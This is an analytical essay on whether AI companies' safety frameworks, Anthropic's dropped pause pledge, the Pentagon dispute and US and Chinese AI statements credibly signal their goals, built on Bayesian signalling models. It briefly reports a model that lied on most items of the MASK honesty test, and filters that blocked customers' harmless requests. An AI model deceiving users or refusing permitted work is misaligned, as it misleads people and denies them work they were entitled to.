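In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether outsiders test a company's models by attacking them, and searched for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%.

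Every company had signed the commitments, so an observer could not tell from the signatures which companies would follow through. The scores vary, but they measure disclosure. A company earned a point only if Wang and colleagues found adequate documentation published by the company itself, whatever it was doing in private. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise of any public reporting.

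The lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Eleven companies scored zero. Some may have had poor security, and others may have kept good security private to avoid helping attackers. Eight companies met the four indicators on labelling generated images and sound without doing anything, because they made no models that generate such content. This gave each of them as many points as Apple earned in total.

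The scores are even weaker evidence of the companies' goals. All 16 companies described what their models can do, but they also do this to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, met the indicator for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let a federal institute examine their models. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices. If so, a high score may mean that the company had to change little to keep its promise, as was probably true of many of the climate targets that finance and technology firms met. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment, which an observer would need to know to judge their goals.

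### What the frameworks promise

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025. These documents are longer than the earlier promises and set out which risks a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

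A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so technical difficulty does not explain all of the shortfall. The gap between the best practices and the median company was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, even though appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no scientific breakthrough. The best governance practices combined would have scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%.

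These scores measure wording, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may not do what their documents describe. But wording determines what would count as a broken promise. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and no company scored as high as 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise, so its record of keeping its promises is weak evidence of anything. The same is true of states whose alliance treaties let them decide whether they have to fight. Such a framework could be signed at no risk by an indifferent company or by a committed one that did not yet know which safeguards would work, and Stelling and colleagues accept that some of the vagueness may be pragmatic.

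### Disputes over thresholds

A more precise promise gives outsiders something to check. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher describes three disputes over such promises. She writes as a critic, for a campaign group called the Midas Project that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, but she includes the companies' replies.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set the clearest threshold. In August 2025 it published a framework saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks than in one that only converses. xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just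 inside the limit. A developer that trained its model until it passed would get a score like that, but a developer that ignored the limit might also get one by luck.

OpenAI's dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026 and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. In Gallagher's view, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to respond to that rating with safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the wording was clear. Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on an ability that the company cannot yet reliably test. Whether OpenAI now replaces that condition with one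 it can test would help show whether it drafted the clause badly or wanted room to manoeuvre.

Google has promised new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said it had also run further tests and that they confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which the timing makes plausible but does not prove. Even if Google ran the further tests, the public could not see them when the update came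 out.

In all three cases, the company interpreted its own rule in a way that allowed the release, and no outside body could overrule it. This suggests that the frameworks do not constrain companies tightly. It is weaker evidence about the companies' goals, because Gallagher looked specifically for commitments that had failed. Estimating how often companies bend their rules would also require counting the launches they delayed or changed to comply, which they seldom announce.

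California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but the developer still writes the framework. To comply, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher calls much thinner than its voluntary policy. *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces the document's list of changes, in which Anthropic disclosed each change with a short reason. Anthropic revised its risk thresholds in March, June and July 2026, and the July revision brought one of them into line with the voluntary policy, which the company had just updated. But the earlier versions were missing from the hosting portal when the study's researchers collected the document, so a reader there could learn that a threshold had changed but could not compare the wording.

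### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's voluntary policy once contained the strongest promise any of these companies had made. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and described the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

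On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company will take whatever its rivals do from more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not adopt alone. It also introduces regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. However, it moved a future safeguard, security strong enough to stop theft by governments, from its promises to its recommendations.

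Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer would let the least careful companies set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended it more fully in a personal post (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar. He also did not expect a pause to alarm anyone into action. He thought Anthropic would probably become unable to show through tests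 that its models were safe long before it could convince others that they were dangerous. If the company paused during that period, he argued, it would look deluded, and some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

Karnofsky also argued that the pledge was distorting the company's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered the pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgments, but the promise itself creates the incentive. Suppose a company would lose 100 from a pause and expects to lose 20 if it understates the risk. It will admit to crossing the threshold only if it values candour at 80 or more. If admitting it brings no pause and a loss of only 5 from bad publicity, even a company that places no value on candour will do so. Anthropic has in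 effect given up a promise to act in return for a better chance that it will report the danger honestly. Outsiders will find it hard to confirm that its reports are honest, because Anthropic writes them itself and has to submit them to outside review only in narrow circumstances.

### Three readings of the dropped pledge

Observers have interpreted the change in different ways. Anthropic may never have meant to pause, or it may have meant to pause only if its rivals did too. It may also have wanted all along to reduce catastrophic risk, but changed its mind about whether pausing without its rivals would help. These interpretations lead to different predictions about what the company will do next.

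| Reading | If rivals adopt strong safeguards | If rivals do not |
|---|---|---|
| Never meant | Anthropic finds another reason not to delay | It does what is cheap or good for business |
| Meant on condition that rivals did the same | It matches them, and delays its models if it has to | It keeps pace with them and does little more |
| The goal stayed and the means changed | It matches them, and delays its models if it has to | It pays for other ways to reduce the risk, such as lobbying for laws that would bind it |

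Dropping the pledge is, by itself, only weak evidence for any one of the three explanations over the others. Suppose an observer initially gave each a one-in-three chance, and judged that Anthropic would have dropped the pledge by now with a probability of 90% if it never meant it, 80% if it meant it conditionally, and 60% if it changed only the means to its goal. The estimates would move to about 39%, 35% and 26%.

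Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave the most scornful version of the "never meant" reading. He said he had never believed in the policy at all and had been right to call it empty, though a reader then asked where he had said so beforehand (both in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Some of Anthropic's defenders nearly agree with him about the pledge, though not about the company. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would pause for long because of such a policy, and Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would.

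But the rest of the policy did affect what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky describes work across many departments and complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. A company that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to declare the model safe. Still, Anthropic (2026) describes the cost of these safeguards as reasonable, so they show that the company would accept a moderate cost, and a pause would have cost far more.

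The timing is also slight evidence against the view that Anthropic never meant its pledge. A company that makes an insincere pledge benefits for as long as people believe it, so it has reason not to withdraw the pledge until it falls due. Anthropic publicly withdrew its pledge before any threshold had forced a pause, and lost trust as a result. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments. The firms whose climate targets disappeared from their reports abandoned them more quietly. However, Karnofsky says that abandoning the pledge at the last moment would have sent a much worse signal, and a company with no interest in safety could have made the same calculation.

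The original text is a problem for the conditional reading. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous. It allowed for loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, a footnote to version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added the broader condition that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would do so while admitting the danger and pressing the US government to regulate.

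In 2023, however, METR, a research group that worked on such policies with Karnofsky that year, had already suggested that companies include an escape clause of this kind. Karnofsky did not join Anthropic full-time until January 2025, so his view of what the policies were for is not direct evidence of what Anthropic's leaders intended when they adopted theirs. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that nearly every Anthropic employee he discussed the policy with called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. These employees may have been sincere even if some of their colleagues thought of the commitment as conditional. As with the steelmaker's founder and its board, the company may not have had one settled intention.

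On Williams's account of sincerity, what listeners understood matters as much as the footnote. Karnofsky concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause even if other companies did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. If its leaders privately regarded the pledge as conditional and saw that others did not, they fell short of sincerity by not correcting the impression.

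Version 3.0 spells out such conditions in an appendix of commitments related to competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that could greatly speed up AI research, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Testing these promises would separate the "never meant" reading from the other two, but the conditions may never be met. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply, and it decides for itself whether they do.

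Evidence that the company has a lasting goal has to come from what it does instead of pausing. Williams and Freund think the public goals and Risk Reports partly make up for the lost pledge. They also observe that if the problem is collective, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should be pressing hard for stronger regulation, and that its efforts seem to fall short of this. Lobbying for a law that binds Anthropic and its rivals equally would be better evidence than a list of goals it can revise, though, as in the DuPont case, a company may also expect to profit from such a law.

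People disagree about how easily Anthropic can revise its promises. Karnofsky rejects the idea that it can do so at any time, because version 3.0 of the policy took him a year of effort. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, lists four further revisions in less than five months. Some may have been small, but frequent revisions make it harder for outsiders to track what the company has promised.

### The delayed release of Claude

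Observers can also look for times when a company gave something up. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The company said it had not wanted to speed up a race between developers. The 2023 CSET report treated the delay as a credible signal of restraint.

When Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, it may have expected to lose only a few months of modest sales, because few people foresaw how popular such a product would be. The loss looks enormous in hindsight because ChatGPT became a household name and Claude did not. The delay gave Anthropic more time to find faults, postponed the expense of running the model for the public, and let the company watch a rival make the first mistakes. It also gave Anthropic a story about caution to tell recruits, officials and investors later.

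A company that only pretended to care about safety would have released Claude first if it had foreseen the demand for chatbots. Otherwise, it might have waited for ordinary business reasons and later called the delay restraint. The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that few outsiders knew in 2022 that it had a model to hold back, so the delay earned it little praise at the time. Anthropic later disclosed the delay, though, so it could still gain credit for it.

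Anthropic held back while doing so might slow the race, and ended the delay once a competitor had released a similar product and waiting could no longer help. A company would behave roughly this way if it saw restraint as a means to an end, or as something to practise only while others did. The delay fits both of those readings of the dropped pledge better than the idea that the company never cared. It might also have given people in 2023 a reason not to expect Anthropic to pause alone.

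### The dispute with the Pentagon

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic was the first AI company cleared to work on the Pentagon's classified networks. Relations between the two worsened in January 2026, after reports that American forces had used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said it had found no violation of its usage policies.

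The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February the government told its agencies to stop using Claude and moved to label Anthropic a risk to the defence supply chain.

Losing the contract was a small part of what refusing could cost Anthropic. Gallagher cites reports that the company's sales were approaching $20 billion a year, so the whole contract was worth about 1% of one year's revenue. The supply-chain label could cost much more by driving away defence contractors, and an angry government could do further harm. Refusing also had large possible gains. It could win over customers who feared surveillance and help keep employees who might have resigned, and it would spare the company the blame if Claude made a fatal mistake in a weapon.

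A company that did not care about the two limits and had little reputation to gain would have accepted the Pentagon's terms, perhaps while still saying publicly that it opposed both uses. One that depended heavily on a reputation for caution might have refused for that reason alone. Let L be the loss Anthropic expected from refusing and R the expected commercial benefit. By refusing, it showed that it valued the limits at L − R or more. If L was $1 billion and R was $700 million, the limits were worth at least $300 million to it. If R was greater than L, the refusal is no evidence of how much it valued them. Outsiders do not know either figure. But the government made its threats before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knew it was risking a heavy loss. It probably did not know it was risking that much when it held back Claude, so the refusal is the better evidence of the two.

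The refusal came within days of the decision to drop the pause pledge, but there is little evidence that the two were connected. Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on using models, which dropping a promise about developing them did not provide. Some readers still connected the two events, and the headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* placed the change "amid threats" from the Defense Department.

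Anthropic kept one costly position and abandoned another in the same week, and there are at least two possible explanations. One is that a limit on use stops Claude from guiding a weapon even if no other company adopts the limit, whereas Anthropic had concluded that a pause would achieve little unless others joined. Another is that a pause of several years could have cost the company most of its business. Its willingness to risk a government contract does not show that it would have accepted a loss that large for anything.

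## Governments' statements about AI safety

When a government talks about AI safety, voters want to know whether AI will harm them, companies want to know what rules to expect, and rival governments want to know whether a country that gets ahead in AI will use it against them. A government that tries to settle its rivals' doubts is engaged in reassurance, which means signalling to convince another party that one's goals are compatible with its own. Long before AI, political scientists were arguing about whether states can do this.

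### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares reassurance with the signals a state sends to convince a rival that it would fight over something they both want. It finds three barriers that make reassurance harder.

A weak but rising state has reason to cooperate with stronger states whatever its goals, because they could hold it back. It has less reason once it is strong, so its early cooperation is weak evidence of its goals. Suppose an observer gives a rising state an even chance of having compatible goals. If 90% of compatible states and 80% of incompatible ones cooperate while weak, cooperation raises the estimate only to 53%. If 90% of compatible states but only 20% of incompatible ones would still cooperate once strong, cooperation at that stage would raise it to 82%, but by then the observer may be too weak to respond if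 the state's goals prove incompatible. American officials faced this problem in the early 2000s. China had done little to challenge the existing order, but even a hostile China would have behaved that way to protect its economic growth. Threats become more believable as a state rises, since a state willing to fight today will be more willing when it is stronger.

Another barrier is that well-meaning states avoid signals that leave them exposed. A government that means to carry out a threat can stake its reputation on it without expecting to lose that reputation, but proving peaceful intent usually requires a government to cut its forces, forgo territorial gains or depend on a rival's trade, and any of these could help an enemy. If peaceful governments therefore offer only small concessions, hostile ones can copy them without giving up much.

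Observers often cannot tell which issue motivates an act. China may want the South China Sea for its natural resources, for reasons of national identity, for military advantage or for control of shipping, and only the last two matter much to the United States. A state with threatening aims will claim harmless ones, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its aggression as the reunification of ethnic Germans. When states already know they disagree, they do better by being frank about what they want most. In the 1960s the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more believable.

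Observers can also mistake a state with compatible goals for a hostile one. In the late 19th century a rising United States kept tariffs high and quarrelled with Britain over the Western Hemisphere. Once those quarrels ended in America's favour, the two countries' goals proved largely compatible.

### The case that reassurance can work

The political scientist Andrew Kydd is more optimistic, arguing that states can build trust in stages, for instance by signing a trade treaty and then, once it has reassured both sides, a security treaty. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes the general argument that a benign state should always be able to find a signal costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk.

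Suppose lasting cooperation is worth 10 to a compatible state, and an incompatible state would gain 6 by winning its rival's trust and then betraying it. If a concession would set either state back by 8, only the compatible state would make it. But if the incompatible state is growing stronger, the betrayal might be worth 15, and it would then match any concession the compatible state could accept. There may also be no concession of the right size. If the only ones available would set a state back by 4 or 12, both states would make the smaller one, and the compatible state would not make the larger. In Spence's example, education that came in blocks of one unit or three failed as a signal for the same reason.

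Yoder thinks reassurance remains possible under some conditions. An observer can slightly contain a rising state however it behaves, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be cooperative. If this lowered the value of betrayal from 15 to 7 and the value of cooperation from 10 to 9, a concession that gives up 8 would again reassure the observer. The observer can also withdraw from a region, which gives a hostile state less reason to hide its aims there. Kydd's stages are most convincing when they concern the same issue. A government can keep a trade treaty because it likes trade and still want its neighbour's land.

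### The same barriers in AI

Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to the United States, which might acquire very powerful AI well before other countries do. Although it is already the strongest state, it would then be in the position of Yoder's rising state. Its restraint today, while other countries can still hurt it, would be weak evidence of how it would act once they no longer could. Its leaders' ambitions may also grow once they can achieve more.

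Showing a commitment to AI safety may also expose a government to its rivals. It could open its data centres to foreign inspectors, but the inspectors might learn how to build the same models. If it slowed its own developers instead, a rival might use the time to overtake them. The motive behind an AI policy is hard to identify, too. A rule that companies must test their models' hacking ability could be meant to protect hospitals, to help the government's own hackers, or both.

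*Demonstrating Restraint* models how large the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint would have to be to remove any gain from breaking it. Suppose an attack by a frightened rival would reduce the leading state's payoff by 20, while dominating its rivals would add 30 for an aggressive government and nothing for a restrained one. With a penalty of 30, even an aggressive government would have nothing to gain by breaking the promise. But rivals can't infer the government's goals from the promise, because aggressive and restrained governments would both make it to avoid the attack.

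The promise reveals a government's goals only if an aggressive government would rather be attacked than make it. The penalty for breaking the promise must therefore be at least 50, so that making and then breaking it would leave the government no better off than a war. The aggressive government must also think that leaving its advantage unused would be at least as bad as a war, perhaps because a rival would catch up. Patell and Guest prove that without this second condition, no penalty would make the promise distinguish the two types of government.

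Rivals may not need that much proof. They may doubt that AI can give any country such dominance, that the United States will get there first, or that it would use the power against them. Suppose a rival puts the chances of these three things at 50%, 60% and 80%, and would attack only if the combined chance were above 20%. The combined chance is 24%, which is above that threshold. If a few modest signals lower the last figure to 60%, the combined chance falls to 18% and the rival holds back, although it still thinks the United States more likely than not to use such power against it.

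### Signals an aggressive state would find expensive

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage adds to the measures that Patell and Guest discuss a government could take. His are meant to show that a company or an army is not a significant danger to third parties. He wants neutral auditors who can confirm a claim without passing on the evidence, tracking of the computing power used for AI, and rewards for whistleblowers anywhere who expose false claims. He also wants trial inspections, inspired by an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

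The table shows what some of these measures would cost a government that intends to keep its promise, and the extra cost to one that does not.

| Measure | Cost to a restrained government | Further cost to an aggressive one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | Almost none | Damage to its reputation | A dominant state may not care |
| Research on making AI obey its rules | Money and researchers | None | Developers want this anyway |
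| A law requiring Congress to be consulted before a first strike | Slower decisions | A public fight with Congress | The law may not cover very short or covert attacks |
| Keeping AI chips in another country | Risk that the host seizes them | Loss of the chips | Domination may be worth more |
| Automatic locks on key assets after a first strike | Risk of a false alarm | Loss of the assets | It could build replacements without locks |
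| Tracking chips and paying whistleblowers | Risk of leaked secrets | Risk that someone exposes a hidden project | Says little about later use of known projects |

Only the chips and the locks would impose a large loss on an aggressive government at the moment it broke its word. Patell and Guest prefer chips to a deposit of money because a government could wait until it got the money back and then attack. The United States could keep chips in another country and use them remotely as long as it kept its word, and the host country could destroy them if it did not. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for automatic punishment. If a party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

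Brundage's tracking and rewards would make a breach easier to detect, which helps most where a penalty already exists. They may also be easier to obtain than measures like the chips and the locks. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures now, and they do not find it obvious that it should. Even milder steps could backfire, since rivals might take a new law on AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

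### The American record in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump posted that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026) reports that he also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he presented himself as a sufficient guardrail. The post seems to have been aimed at Americans, both those who wanted limits on AI and those who feared limits would hurt business. It was cheap talk, though Trump made a reversal more embarrassing by tying himself personally to the position, declaring "I am the Hoax Buster" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). Foreign governments could learn little from the post about whether the United States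 would use AI against them, and if anything it gave them reason to worry about accidents.

Fifteen days later Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should have:

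- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says laws might eventually make sense, and Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, so its main audience was probably a worried public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent advocate of slower development, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

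The government would lose little by reversing the accord, because the companies made nearly all the promises. None of the four layers limits what the government may do with the AI models. A president who wanted to avoid regulating AI would also have had reason to sign, since voluntary controls can weaken the demand for a law, as in the model of voluntary pollution cuts.

On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it would consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, and coordinate federal work to keep America in the lead. That purpose could please Americans and worry rivals. Foreign analysts may have learned more from the membership, which includes the Pentagon's chief technology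 officer. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted a charter in mid-October. Dissolving it would disrupt some officials' work and draw criticism, but it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so Trump could ignore it instead.

Trump's remarks in November were more mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In the earlier remark he offered some reassurance to Americans worried about AI, and in the later one he warned other governments not to expect strict rules. The two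 are consistent if the guardrails are voluntary. Both were vague enough that Trump could tighten or loosen policy without contradicting himself, so he would lose almost nothing by reversing course.

The announcement of 3 December was more specific. The companies are to form their internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they only "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. The White House published the dates on social media, which suggests it wanted the public to see progress.

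The dates make a failure easier to notice, and they fall within weeks, while the same people are still in charge. A company that missed one would embarrass itself, might displease the president, and would make the administration look ineffective. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size. Because the auditors report to the company's own board, a foreign government will learn only what the company or the White House chooses to publish.

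A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead of China, avoid new laws and calm voters could have made all of these statements. One that had long feared a catastrophe would probably not have called it a hoax in September. Trump may have become more concerned after that. The December dates fit this explanation slightly better than the earlier statements do, but they are weak evidence for it because they required so little of him. They are even weaker evidence of whether the United States would use powerful AI against other countries, because they did not address that question.

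### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Call and the White House Accord, while Google and Meta signed only the Accord.

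The Call has a more international audience, since it asks signatories to share warnings with one another. Sharing them could hurt a signatory, because an alert may embarrass its own companies or reveal a weakness. But a signatory that stops testing can say that a test was not appropriate, and without a deadline it is never clearly late. Signatories can therefore back out with little consequence, and in this respect the December dates in Washington are the stronger commitment. France and Canada probably also gave up little by joining, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

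Neither the United States nor China signed. As with human rights treaties, refusing to sign does not prove bad intentions. A government might refuse because it means to take risks, because it distrusts the other signatories, or because it takes even vague promises seriously.

### China's statements and conduct

China's official statements are more supportive of international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for human control of AI and respect for other countries' sovereignty. The following month, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. When Trump dismissed the risks of AI in September 2026, the headline of Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted him with a worried Europe and China.

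China addresses these statements largely to other governments, including developing countries that might buy its technology or support its proposals. If it reversed them, it could lose some of that support. The domestic penalty would be small because China's leaders face no opposition party that could punish them for a broken promise. The penalty would also be small for American leaders, who do face an opposition party, because voters, according to evidence Yoder cites, punish broken assurances to foreign rivals less than broken threats, or not at all.

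A Chinese government with hostile aims could have made the same statements, because countries trying to catch up benefit from rules that restrain the leading country, and China has gained in the past from cooperating while it grew. Even an agreement between rivals can reveal little about their aims. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a government that planned to dominate the world would also want to keep control of its own weapons.

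China's domestic AI rules cost its companies more than a declaration does. Since August 2023, China has required security assessments for many public chatbots. The same rules require chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values", so it is hard to tell how much of the government's concern is about dangerous AI and how much is about dissent. The rules also give little indication of what the Chinese army will do with AI, because they concern services offered to the public.

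The rest of China's foreign policy is hard to read too. China once played down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea, and now stresses its willingness to fight for them. An American official might conclude that the earlier moderation was a pretence. Yoder suggests that China may instead have changed its message because it had less to gain from reassuring Americans, and more from looking determined, once they came to see the two countries' goals as incompatible. Its newer statements may therefore exaggerate its hostility, just as the older ones may have understated it.

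Either government could give better evidence by letting the other's experts take part in a trial inspection of the kind Brundage proposes. Allowing an inspection of one ageing data centre would be as safe for an aggressive government as for a well-meaning one. An aggressive government would have more to fear from inspections of the sites where its companies train their best models, but those are also the sites a well-meaning government would most want to protect.

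## Estimating an actor's goals from its signals

An observer who wants to know what a company or government values can work through four steps.

1. List the types of actor that might send the signal, including types with mixed motives.
2. Estimate how likely each type would be to send it.
3. Update the estimates with Bayes' rule.
4. Ask what each type would do if its incentives changed, and look for occasions when they did.

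Suppose an observer gives an AI company an even chance of caring about the dangers it warns of. If 90% of caring companies and 60% of indifferent ones would issue the warning, it raises the chance that this company cares to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

If only 10% of indifferent companies would issue it, the chance rises to 90%. Caring companies behave the same way in both cases, so the observer should spend most of her effort working out what an indifferent company would do. If she thinks 60% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure, she should use their average, 35%, which gives a chance of 72%.

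Two types are often too few, because an actor can care about a goal only weakly. Suppose a strongly committed steelmaker would cut its emissions even at a heavy loss, a weakly committed one would accept only a small loss, and an indifferent one would accept none. The table shows the estimates of an observer who first sees a steelmaker pledge to make the cut, and then sees it continue after the reward for doing so has ended.

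| Type | Starting estimate | Would pledge | Estimate after the pledge | Would continue without the reward | Estimate if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly committed | 25% | 90% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| Weakly committed | 50% | 80% | 53% | 20% | 28% |
| Indifferent | 25% | 50% | 17% | 5% | 2% |

After the pledge, there is an 83% chance that the firm cares to some degree, but only a 38.5% chance that it would continue without the reward. An observer who asked only whether the firm cared would be much too confident that it would do so.

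### Counting one incentive once

Companies seldom send just one signal. Suppose an AI company issues a warning, signs a pledge, funds a safety institute, endorses a bill and appoints a safety officer. Suppose also that 90% of companies that care about safety would do each of these things, compared with 60% of indifferent companies, so each signal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the five signals were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the chance that the company cares about safety would rise from 50% to 88%.

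But one incentive may explain all five signals. An indifferent company that issued the warning to head off a strict law has the same reason to send the other four. The observer should therefore ask how likely each type of company would be to send the next signal, given that it has already sent the earlier ones. If a caring company would send it 98% of the time and an indifferent one 95%, each further signal has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03, and the five together raise the chance that the company cares to 63%. She would learn more from one act that went against the incentive, such as support for the strict law.

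### Evidence that separates motives

Statements an actor made before the incentive existed are useful evidence of its goals because the incentive cannot explain them. If a steelmaker's founder campaigned for lower emissions ten years before any customer asked about them, she was not doing it to please customers. She may have been trying to please someone else, though, and her goals may have changed since. The company may also now be run by managers who never shared her views.

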